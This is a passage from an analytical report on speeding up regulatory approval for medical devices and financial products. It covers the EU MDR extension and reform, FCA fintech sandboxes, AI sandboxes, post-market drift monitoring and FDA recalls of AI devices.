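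To qualify for the extra years, companies needed a quality system that met the MDR's requirements and an application to a notified body by 26 May 2024, and a signed agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. These deadlines prevented companies from using the extra time without starting the process.

The extension helped patients who depended on devices that would otherwise have left the market. It also favoured companies that already had products on sale, because new products have needed full MDR certification since 2021. A start-up with a better monitor must meet the stricter rules before its first sale, while an established rival can sell an older monitor until the end of 2028. Companies that had paid for certification early lost part of their advantage over those that had waited. If companies now expect another extension whenever enough of them are late, they have less reason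 to prepare for the next deadline.

The extension also lengthened the freeze. A diagnostic app that was in Class I in May 2021 can stay on sale for seven years and seven months, as long as it isn't significantly changed. A company that updates monthly would release 91 versions in that time without adding a new diagnostic feature.

### What faster entry meant before the reform

Under the directives, companies often introduced devices in Europe before the US, which allows a rough comparison of a faster route with a slower one. *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, and 129 of those (63%) had entered the EU first.

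Hwang and colleagues found safety alerts or recalls up to January 2016 for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After they adjusted for other differences, devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2).

Lighter review may not have caused the whole difference. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that never received US approval, and some companies may have chosen Europe because they doubted their devices would satisfy the FDA. That would still reflect badly on the European route, because it would mean an easier test attracted weaker products, as Bates and colleagues' model of drug trials predicts. The number of alerts and recalls also depends on how closely companies monitor their products.

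Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied how much testing before approval is worthwhile, using data on coronary stents, small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. American regulators required larger trials than European notified bodies, so new stents reached Europe earlier and in greater variety. But European physicians knew less about each new stent, and their choices shifted as they gained experience with it. American physicians' choices were steadier from the start, which suggests that they had already learned from the trials some of what European physicians learned through use.

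Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to weigh earlier access against better information. They concluded that American requirements were close to the level that would maximize total benefit, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. In a 2015 working paper, they also estimated that active monitoring after release could raise total benefit by up to 24%. Their results depend on the model's assumptions and come from one high-risk product.

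Both studies concern a product's first approval, and an update to a familiar device usually involves less uncertainty. But one of Grennan and Town's findings, that physicians learned about stents by using the same model for months, may apply more strongly to software. If a company replaces its software every month, physicians have little time to learn a version's weaknesses before the next one arrives.

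### The Commission's 2025 proposal

According to Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), the Commission's evaluation of the MDR found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. In October 2024, the European Parliament had already called for a revision that would remove unnecessary recertification (RAPS, 2024). But that same month, the European Patients Forum warned against "quick fixes" (Euronews, 2024).

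The Commission published its proposal on 16 December 2025. It expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The total saving is about 2% of the European device market, which was worth roughly €170 billion in 2024.

Several of the changes would affect how companies update their products. *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, describes the change plans and the longer deadline for reporting incidents. ZWP online (2026), a German dental trade paper, describes the new audit rules.

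| | Under the MDR now | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Expire after five years at most | No fixed expiry, with periodic reviews |
| Changes to a certified device | Notified bodies interpret differently which changes need approval | Three categories: no prior notice, prior notice, or prior approval |
| Planned changes | No change plans (PCCPs) in device law | The company and its notified body can agree on a plan |
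| Announced surveillance audits | At least every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Unannounced audits | At least every five years | Only if the notified body suspects a problem |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |

The three categories would help the monitor's maker most with ordinary updates, because it could release a bug fix without asking anyone and would know in advance which changes needed approval. MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports this clearer division. But if the company categorizes its own changes and nobody checks, it has an incentive to choose the lightest category, so notified bodies would need to examine a sample of these decisions at each audit.

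Unlike the FDA's plans, the European change plans could cover changes to a company's quality system as well as to its devices, so a notified body could approve in advance how a company will alter its own testing. This would bring the plans closer to process approval. Advance approval could help a company move from manual to automated tests, but it could also let a company drop tests it finds inconvenient, unless the plan requires the new tests to catch every fault the old tests caught.

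Certificates without an expiry date would free notified bodies from repeating full assessments of products that have hardly changed. But recertification also lets them reassess a product that has changed a great deal in small steps. For software, notified bodies could schedule the periodic reviews after a set number of releases.

The longer reporting deadline is poorly suited to fast updates. If a hospital finds a dangerous fault just after one monthly release, the company could ship the next version before it had to report the fault to the authorities. The extra 15 days would most benefit companies without good telemetry, since those with it can quickly find out what happened and hardly need the time.

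### Who would check, and how often

The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. In July, Oliver Schenk, the member of parliament in charge of the proposal, expected negotiations to begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

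On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, called the result a missed chance for patient safety and warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks. In an earlier open letter, reported by ZWP online, it had joined other associations of testing companies and notified bodies in defending yearly audits and unannounced visits. They argued that inspectors who come only when they suspect a problem will often come after somebody has been hurt.

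These associations have an obvious interest, since companies pay notified bodies for the checks that the proposal would remove. TÜV-Verband's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists keeping recertification among its aims. The open letter also objects to compulsory discounts for small companies, which make up about 90% of the industry. The signatories say the lost income could drive some notified bodies out of the market. They could be right despite their interest, and having fewer notified bodies would make the old bottleneck worse.

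Their main evidence comes from TÜV Süd, one of the largest notified bodies, which says that it found about 62,000 defects in some 7,300 reviews and that 65% of the defects were relevant to safety. That is more than five safety-related defects per review, which suggests that manufacturers' own checks miss a lot. But TÜV Süd decided what counted as a defect, and the total does not distinguish a missing document from a dangerous product. It also does not show how many of these problems companies would have corrected anyway, or how many an inspector would have found by visiting only companies under suspicion.

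MedTech Europe replies that periodic reviews based on a device's risk would maintain oversight while removing an artificial bottleneck. This argument is reasonable for low-risk products with a long record, but weaker for unannounced visits. Nobody had much reason to suspect Poly Implant Prothèse while it was hiding its silicone, and the proposal would largely restore the standard the Court of Justice described in 2017. Unannounced visits also take little work compared with a full recertification, so removing them would free little capacity.

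The frequency of audits could decide whether firms invest in safety. In the small model of one firm's choice, a regulator whose appraisals were easy to fool had to catch about 9.4% of non-compliant firms each year to make investing in safety more profitable than writing the documents without building anything. Yearly audits that catch 12% would be enough, but audits every two years would not be if they catch half as many, or 6% a year. Real detection rates are unknown, so the EU could first extend the interval between audits for a random half of companies and compare what auditors find in each group.

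German social insurers (DSV, 2026) asked the EU to extend a procedure in which independent experts check notified bodies' assessments of certain high-risk devices. The insurers are large customers and use the results when they decide what to pay for, so this is one of the few places in European device regulation where a safer product could directly win business.

### Where AI devices now stand

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists existing product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A, including medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly, in addition to their own rules. For products covered by Section B, the older product law remains the main framework, and legislators can add AI requirements to it later.

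The Commission's December 2025 proposal would move devices to Section B. On 26 March 2026, during separate talks on amending the AI Act, the European Parliament backed the same move by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. The member states resisted, and the talks collapsed over the dispute on 28 April, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached*. The 7 May compromise moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. The final regulation took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

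The arrangement may not last, because the proposal to move devices is still part of the MDR reform. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) predicts that the question will mainly be settled in that reform. TÜV-Verband's complaint after the committee vote mentioned exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the move.

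Industry wants a single procedure. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. The MDR already requires the company to prove that its software works clinically and to monitor it after release. MedTech Europe argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat this work without adding any meaningful safety check. The European doctors' organisation CPME (2026) wants the AI Act to keep applying. It notes that the Act already allows simplifications for medical devices and that stable rules have value in themselves.

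Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at the Dresden University of Technology, welcomed the idea of putting the AI requirements into device law but told Medical Device Network that the transition could be disorderly. It was unclear when or whether all of the requirements, particularly the rules on human oversight that most concerned him, would reappear there. He also thought that responsible companies developing AI products were "likely already doing most of the things that the AI Act required". If he is right, dropping the requirements would save those companies little beyond paperwork and would most benefit companies that had never done what the Act required.

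## Running supervised trials: fintech sandboxes

Financial regulators use regulatory sandboxes to let firms try out new products under supervision for a few months. A firm needs full permission only if it wants to continue after the trial. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first sandbox in 2015 and took its first applications in 2016. By 2021, 57 countries had sandboxes for fintech, or financial services built on new technology (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). Their spread has given researchers enough firms to compare, which neither Pre-Cert nor the first change plans (PCCPs) did.

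### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has built an app that tells people how to invest their savings. To enter the sandbox, it must meet the five conditions in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*. The app must fall within the FCA's remit and serve the UK market, do something genuinely new, and be likely to benefit consumers. The firm must need the sandbox's help and be ready to test the app, with a plan, safeguards and the means to compensate customers.

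The last condition is odd for a regime that might reward safety. The FCA counts "significant regulatory compliance resource" against an applicant, because such a firm should be able to manage alone. A start-up that has already hired a strong compliance team could therefore lose its place to one that hasn't, though the condition is sensible if the aim is to help newcomers. The FCA's *Theme 4* reports that the sandbox accepted only 10% of 142 applications in 2025/26. Across the sandbox and a related advice service, the most common reason for refusal was that the firm had not shown it needed support.

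The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes what happens next.

| Stage | Usual time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | 2–3 weeks | Staff decide whether the application deserves a full assessment |
| Full assessment | 8–12 weeks | A panel of senior FCA staff accepts or rejects it |
| Preparation | About 4 weeks, plus time for any authorisation | The firm and its case officer prepare the test, and the firm applies for restricted authorisation if it needs it |
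| Test | About 6 months | The firm serves customers within the agreed limits |
| Final report | Within 3 months of the test | The firm tells the FCA what it found |
| Exit | Varies | The firm stops, or applies to have the restrictions lifted |

Even the shortest of these times add up to about 40 weeks from application to the end of the test, not counting authorisation. The sandbox is therefore a slow way to release a finished product, but firms can also use it to test an unfinished one. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (Fahy, 2022) explains that ordinary authorisation requires a definite description of how a product will work. Many start-ups prefer to release a rough version and revise it several times as customers respond. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) says that about a third of the firms that tested in the first round changed their business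 model significantly before a wider launch.

#### Limits, safeguards and compensation

The FCA strictly limits the size of each test. Its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* says that ordinary consumers should not bear the risks. These consumers can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and can turn to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated investors may sometimes agree to weaker rights. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the FCA also considered making every firm cover all its customers' losses, including investment losses, but preferred to agree on compensation case by case.

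Case officers add safeguards to suit the product. In the first year, firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free, so the FCA made it hold enough extra capital to fund those loans. Every firm must also have a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

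Firms testing automated advice usually had to have a qualified adviser check it. In one test, customers received the app's report at once but were told not to act on it until they got a second message, sent after the adviser's check. This protects the people in the trial well, but it is also the safeguard a firm will most want to drop when it has a million customers, so the regulator needs to know how often the adviser overruled the app. The FCA described these checks but did not give that figure.

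### Which rules the FCA relaxes

The FCA advertised the sandbox as a "safe space", and some firms took this to mean that they could test without authorisation. They soon learned otherwise, according to Fahy, who interviewed 21 fintech firms, 15 of them participants, and collected questionnaires from 32. The FCA planned to use four tools, all of them fairly modest:

- **Restricted authorisation.** The firm still needs authorisation, but the FCA adjusts the requirements to the size of the test. This was the tool it used most in the first year.
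- **Individual guidance.** The FCA explains how a rule applies to the product and won't act against a firm that follows the explanation.
- **Waivers.** The FCA can suspend one of its own rules if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would miss its purpose, and if suspending it would not harm the agency's objectives.
- **No-enforcement letters.** The FCA promises not to take action over the test if the firm keeps to the agreed conditions. It can still close the test, and the firm remains liable to its customers.

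A firm with 50 customers has less to prove than one with 5,000, but the FCA requires both to protect customers to the same standard. The FCA could not exempt firms from UK or EU financial law, and they still had to satisfy the tax and privacy authorities. Some start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests but could not meet the entry requirements for insurers, even on a small scale, so they had to partner with an established insurer.

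Several firms told Fahy that the sandbox was no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation. A third of the firms that answered the questionnaire wanted to join to make sure they complied with the law, and half as many wanted to make authorisation cheaper, easier or quicker. Some firms found too little regulation a problem, because they would not test a product until they knew how the law applied to it.

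Fahy spoke only to small and medium-sized firms, and participants have some incentive to describe the process as demanding. Still, if the FCA relaxes its rules so little, good results from its sandbox would mostly be evidence for close supervision and free advice, and only weak evidence that relaxing rules is safe.

### Whether firms did better

Firms entered the sandbox at different times, so Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), compared changes in funding at firms that had just entered with changes at similar firms that had not. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

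The sandbox seems to have helped investors judge start-ups and helped firms deal with regulation. Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who would find it hardest to judge a start-up for themselves. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules.

Hellmann and colleagues separated two possible explanations. Under screening, the sandbox attracts and selects firms that would have done well anyway. Under momentum, taking part improves a firm's prospects. They matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 others of the same age and industry and checked whether each firm raised capital in each quarter.

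| | Share of quarters in which firms raised capital |
|---|---|
| Comparison firms | 12.8% |
| Sandbox firms, whole period | 17.4% |
| Sandbox firms, before entry | 19.6% |
| Sandbox firms, after entry | 16.2% |

Sandbox firms did better than the comparison firms, which is some evidence of screening. They did no better after entry than before (the small fall was not statistically significant), so there was no sign of momentum. Similarly, sandbox firms had more employees than the comparison firms but did not grow significantly after they joined.

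#### Why the two studies disagree

Selection bias is a problem for any study of this kind, because the FCA chooses firms that are ready to launch, and these firms are often about to look for money. Suppose a start-up would have raised £1 million next spring in any case. It enters the sandbox in the autumn because its product is nearly finished, then raises the money as planned. In a comparison of its funding before and after entry, the whole £1 million would look like an effect of the sandbox. Using firms that enter later as the comparison group addresses the objection that sandbox firms are better than others, but it does not solve this timing problem.

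Hellmann and colleagues think that different statistical models explain part of the disagreement. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics, while Hellmann and colleagues estimated one average change for all firms. The smaller study is also imprecise. Its main estimate is compatible with effects from a fall of about 8 percentage points in the quarterly chance of raising capital to a rise of about 6. A 6-point rise would matter a lot to a start-up, so the study does not show that the sandbox has no effect.

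The sandbox probably both selects promising firms and makes investors more willing to fund some of them, especially the least known. How much each effect contributes is still uncertain.

#### Benefits to rivals

Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more high-growth start-ups appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of its rivals raised money after a year. They tested nine time lags for each outcome, so one or two of these results could be luck.

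Fintech sandboxes can raise standards across an industry while giving each firm little reason to go first, plausibly because competitors can copy approved safeguards. For example, one equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on a set of short online tutorials and quizzes that investors could use to certify themselves. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. Customers benefit when an approved safeguard spreads this quickly, but the firm that paid to develop it soon loses its lead.

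### What happened to the customers

Investors will fund a product that harms its customers if they expect a profit. A lender that traps people in expensive debt could count as a success in either study by raising capital, surviving for years and filing patents. Neither study shows whether sandbox firms harmed fewer customers than other firms.

The FCA's own 2017 report on the sandbox's first year does not settle this either. Three of the sandbox's four aims were about getting products to market and helping firms raise money. The fourth was to build in consumer protection, and the FCA offered three signs of success: all tests had followed the standard safeguards, firms had developed further ones, and one firm had used its exit plan after too few customers signed up. It did not count complaints, compensation or customers who lost money. In 2026 the FCA's published measures of its innovation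 work were still applications, acceptance rates and reasons for refusal.

Trials can measure what happens to customers. In one early test, a bank and a fintech company offered customers a tool that suggested when to move money into savings, and those customers saved significantly more than a comparable control group. More recently, Count Finance used the sandbox to test the accuracy of fully automated financial advice, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Regulators need results like these, but firms report them one at a time and choose most of the measures themselves.

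Small trials also miss rare harms. If an app gives ruinous advice to one customer in 1,000, a trial with 500 customers has about a 61% chance of seeing no such case. A launch to a million people would produce about 1,000. Six months is too short for some products, since the harm from bad pension advice may not show for decades. Fahy adds that sandbox tests are not representative experiments, and warns that regulators may come to treat them as if they were.

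The FCA could learn more by following firms after they leave the sandbox, for example by comparing complaints per customer at former participants with those at similar firms that never took part.

Evidence from Canada suggests that a trial without a firm end can turn into a permanent set of lighter rules, without the limits on customers. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the firms had nominally left. They tended to act on risks that resembled those of ordinary securities, or after serious harm to consumers had drawn public attention.

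### An American lender that left its trial to update faster

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, tried a related arrangement that did produce figures on customers. In September 2017 it gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, which helps banks decide whom to lend to. Upstart's machine-learning model used information such as education and employment as well as credit history, which might have led it to discriminate against some groups. In the letter, the Bureau's staff said they did not currently intend to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model and share the results.

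The Bureau published some of them in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional credit model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The company's tests found no disparities that required further analysis under its agreement with the Bureau.

This is much closer to a measure of safety than the amount of capital a firm has raised, but Upstart supplied the results itself, and the published figures left out how many of the additional borrowers later failed to repay. The omission matters because a loan that someone can't afford may leave them worse off than a refusal.

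The gap between two groups' approval rates can also widen when both rates rise by a similar percentage. Suppose the conventional model approved 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. If approvals rise by a quarter in both, the rates become 75% and 50%, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 25.

The Bureau renewed the letter in November 2020 for three years. In April 2022, Upstart told the Bureau that it wanted to add many new variables to its model. The Bureau said it would need time to review them. Upstart then asked the Bureau to terminate the letter so that it could change the model without waiting, and the Bureau did so in June 2022.

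Lenders without such a letter could change their models without asking the Bureau first, so the letter gave Upstart legal certainty but slowed its updates. When it had to choose, Upstart gave up the certainty, and the Bureau lost the reports that came with the letter just as the model was about to change substantially. A change plan might have prevented this by specifying in advance which discrimination tests a new variable had to pass.

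### Riskwashing

Critics also worry that a regulator's name may mislead people who never read the test results. Brown and Piroska (2021) criticized sandboxes as "riskwashing", or making a product look safe through a superficial or narrow assessment of its risks. Unlike cosmetic compliance, in which a firm misleads its regulator, riskwashing can mislead customers and investors even when the firm has been honest, because they read more into the regulator's involvement than it justifies.

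Fahy's case study partly supports the charge. Banks, insurers and investors had often feared that a start-up's product was illegal, and the FCA's interest reassured them. One participant took a hesitant insurer to the FCA, and the insurer then went ahead. Acceptance into the sandbox was enough to make some firms credible before their tests had begun.

However, Fahy found no sign that the FCA assessed firms less thoroughly in the sandbox than in its other procedures, and most participants found the sandbox demanding. Fahy concludes that the case study can neither confirm nor refute riskwashing. The FCA now tells applicants to avoid seeking endorsement. This is sensible advice, but it won't stop investors from treating acceptance into the sandbox as an endorsement.

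The effect matters for safety competition because firms are admitted before the test, so admission can't show whose product is safer. If admission alone attracts customers and capital, firms have good reason to write an attractive application and less reason to do well in the test. The FCA could weaken this effect by publishing test results along with the names of the firms it accepts. It keeps firms' proposals confidential, and firms that fail do not have to explain publicly what went wrong, so their rivals may repeat the same mistakes.

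### Privilege over rivals

Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, think sandboxes can be valuable but worry about the firms left outside. A regulator that helps some firms and not their competitors may distort the market, and investors may struggle to tell a good product from one the government is propping up. The regulator may also start to trade favours with the firms it has chosen.

Their main remedy is to admit as many qualified firms as possible under clear rules set in advance. They would also publish detailed findings, keep trials no longer than necessary and make clear that a firm's absence from the sandbox is no reason to suspect it. Open entry would reduce the privilege. But close supervision is expensive, and the FCA supported about as many firms in 2025/26 as in the previous year even though applications had nearly tripled. A regulator that admitted every qualified firm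 with the same staff would have to supervise each one less closely.

Knight and Mitchell suggest letting industry groups manage entry for their members, which would ease the workload. It would also recreate a problem seen with notified bodies, because an industry group depends on its members' fees and has little reason to turn them away.

### The case against copying sandboxes for AI

Allen argues that ten years of fintech sandboxes give only limited support for AI sandboxes. The evidence shows that sandboxes benefit participating firms, but not that they benefit the public. Regulators also learn from an unusual group of firms, because those that already comply with the law don't need to apply and those that think the law doesn't cover them don't bother to. A regulator that has chosen a firm and spent months helping it may come to want the firm to succeed, and may be reluctant to share bad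 news with other regulators.

She also objects to the cost of sandboxes. In a 2019 report backed by the United Nations, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The report also found that regulators could resolve most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial, often through a cheaper advice office.

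International trials have done badly too. A global network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Of the 38 firms that applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. AI products that cross borders would face the same difficulty.

Allen also doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify special treatment. This doubt rests on evidence from 2024 and early 2025 and is less convincing now, but the rest of her argument doesn't depend on it. Her stronger point is that AI companies already attract enormous investment. If the best-documented benefit of a sandbox is easier access to capital, they have little need for one.

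Defenders reply that legislation is slow and hard to correct. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, points out that the EU first drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, while a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly. He also argues that a controlled trial can reveal risks before a product reaches everyone. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* also credits the FCA's sandbox with helping firms identify safeguards and get to market faster. Fahy thinks the informal conversations between firms and officials are valuable in themselves, and would add protections against capture rather than make sandboxes more like ordinary regulation.

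The FCA's sandbox relaxes so few rules that Allen's description of sandboxes as a rollback of consumer protection fits it poorly. But this doesn't show that the sandbox is needed, because if the useful part is expert advice, a regulator can offer that without one. A live trial is worth running mainly when there is no other way to find something out, such as whether customers will follow an app's advice when their own money is at stake.

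### AI sandboxes in the EU, the UK and the US

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or with other states. If a firm follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it under the Act for breaches during the trial, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which notified bodies and market regulators must take into account, with the aim of speeding up the product's assessment to a reasonable extent. The prospect of faster assessment is a reward that the FCA's sandbox doesn't clearly offer. It could favour careful firms if the reports describe how well a system performed, but if they only list the activities completed, it could favour everyone who took part.

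In the UK, 31% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox and advice service in 2025 proposed to use AI. The FCA has also opened a "Supercharged Sandbox", which accepted 23 of 132 applicants. It gives those firms data, computing power and software for early experiments with AI. They are not yet selling to the public, so the FCA can learn from them without putting customers at risk. The privacy regulator runs a separate sandbox for data protection questions.

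In the US, the proposed Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would create a sandbox for AI in finance. The campaign group Public Citizen opposes the bill in Skerry's *Fact Sheet*, which adds little independent evidence because it relies heavily on Allen's article. Some states have acted before Congress. A Texas law in force since January 2026 allows trials of up to 36 months and requires participants to report every quarter on how their system is performing, how they are reducing its risks, and what feedback users have given.

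The Texas reports and the EU's come closest to measuring safety. EU authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes that cover incidents and good practice. The incident counts will mean little unless the authorities also publish how many people used each system and for how long, because ten incidents among 100 users would be far more alarming than ten among a million.

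## Monitoring after release and withdrawing permission

A sandbox trial lasts a few months, but people may use the resulting product for years. Under most fast routes, the regulator stops examining each new version. It then relies on post-market monitoring (collecting evidence of a product's performance and harms after release) and on its ability to withdraw permission.

### What reports of failures leave out

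Device regulators have traditionally relied on reports of failures that hurt somebody, or could have. These reports matter most, but they come late. Complaints arrive earlier and can reveal a fault that hospital staff have been working around, though many concern trivial problems. Rollbacks are also useful, because a firm that withdraws a version has decided that something was wrong with it, even if no patient was harmed. If a regulator punishes every rollback, firms will soon make fewer of them and leave more faulty versions in use.

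A slow loss of accuracy may not show up in any of these. Suppose hospitals use the brain monitor on 1,000 patients a month who have seizures. At release it detects 95% of them and misses 50 a month. Hospitals then gradually change their electrodes and begin to treat older patients, and the detection rate falls by half a percentage point a month. In the twelfth month the monitor misses 110 patients. Over the year it misses 990, 390 more than if its accuracy had held.

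If hospitals report one missed seizure in 100, because staff seldom learn that the monitor was wrong, the regulator receives about ten reports in the year instead of six. Even with no decline in the monitor's performance, chance would produce ten or more reports about one year in twelve. Individual hospitals wouldn't notice the decline either, because if 100 hospitals use the monitor equally, each goes from missing one patient every two months to missing about one a month.

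The company's stored test recordings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the software hasn't changed and gives the same results on them as it did on the day of release. Somebody has to check it on new patients. If specialists reviewed 500 new seizure cases a month, they would expect to find that the monitor had missed about 25 of them at first and 40 by the sixth month, a rise that chance would rarely produce.

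According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), American rules do not treat this kind of decline as a reportable event. The paper cites a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023, which found the FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

### Deciding in advance what should trigger action

AEGIS is a monitoring system that a company would run itself. Each time the company retrains its model, AEGIS determines whether the company may release the new version and, separately, whether the version already in use is still safe. It tests the new version on data from a fixed set of patients, which the company never uses for training. It tests the version in use on data from a batch of recent patients, which the company then adds to the training data for the next update.

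Afdideh and colleagues first tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These were the main rules:

| Decision | Rule in the sepsis test | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% | The company does not release the new version |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the original version's | Clinicians examine it first |
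| Conditional approval | Patient data differ somewhat from before (drift score of 0.30 to 0.70) | The company releases it with closer monitoring |
| Approve | None of the above | The company releases it |
| Alarm, issued separately | The version in use does badly on recent patients, or the drift score exceeds 0.90 | The company investigates the version in use |

For the first five updates, all the new patients came from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every version. The sixth batch came from a second hospital, the drift score rose to 0.41, and AEGIS gave only conditional approval. The researchers then arranged the data to provoke particular decisions. When they added 25,000 corrupted records, the retrained model's sensitivity fell to 43%. AEGIS rejected it and also issued an alarm about the version in use, so the company had no safe version to offer.

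AEGIS sent the seventh version to clinicians because its sensitivity was 70.2%, about two points below the original's. A regulator would worry that it then approved the eighth version, whose sensitivity was even lower at 69.7%, while raising the alarm about the version in use. Afdideh and colleagues note that a simpler set of rules, without the alarm, would have sent the eighth version to clinicians too. They argue that problems with the version in use strengthen the case for replacing it. That may be right, but when a company wants to replace a failing version with a slightly weak one, a person should probably decide.

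The second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, and the changes in the data came from real differences between groups of patients. A new version had to score at least as well as the last approved one. AEGIS approved five of twelve updates. It accepted the third with a score of 0.690 out of 1 but rejected the eighth with 0.723, because the seventh had scored 0.742. This rule prevents performance from falling slightly with each release. But if the seventh version scored well partly by luck, the rule also blocks later versions that are just as good. Allowing a drop of about 0.02 would have reversed those late rejections.

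How quickly AEGIS detects a change depends on the number of patients. Afdideh and colleagues drew batches of different sizes from the second hospital, 100 of each size. The score crossed the 0.30 threshold in 11% of the batches of 200 patients and in all of the batches of 500. None of the batches from the original hospital caused a false alarm. A small hospital might need many months to see 500 suitable patients.

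The drift score also measures only changes in the patients' data. If physicians adopted a broader definition of a seizure, the recordings would look the same, but more of the monitor's answers would be wrong. Only checking its answers against physicians' diagnoses would reveal these errors.

All of this was a simulation on old records with illustrative thresholds. A company could also set its own thresholds too low, so a regulator would have to approve them beforehand, as the FDA does with the pass marks in a change plan (PCCP). The regulator would also have to receive the log of every decision.

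### What recalls of AI devices reveal

Recalls are the best-documented sign of trouble after release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. At the end of the study, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

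About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. That figure somewhat overstates the risk of the first year, because many AI devices were too new to have had later recalls. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, imply that companies recall 3.4% of devices in the first year and about 1.6% a year over the next two. So the first year does seem to be the riskiest, and a regulator with few inspectors should concentrate them on newly cleared devices.

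Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. This is the most useful finding for designing a fast route, because a regulator can require clinical validation before release.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and almost 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The study did not adjust for the number of units in use, and a company has many more chances to discover a fault in a product used in 1,000 hospitals than in one used in ten. Large companies may also have better systems for finding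 and reporting faults.

A newer study found weaker evidence that devices without clinical studies are recalled more often. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, stopping slightly earlier than Lee and colleagues did. Companies had recalled 43 (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. They estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide margins of error.

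Hardware mattered more, with companies recalling 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which could explain part of the difference they found if public companies make more of the devices that include it.

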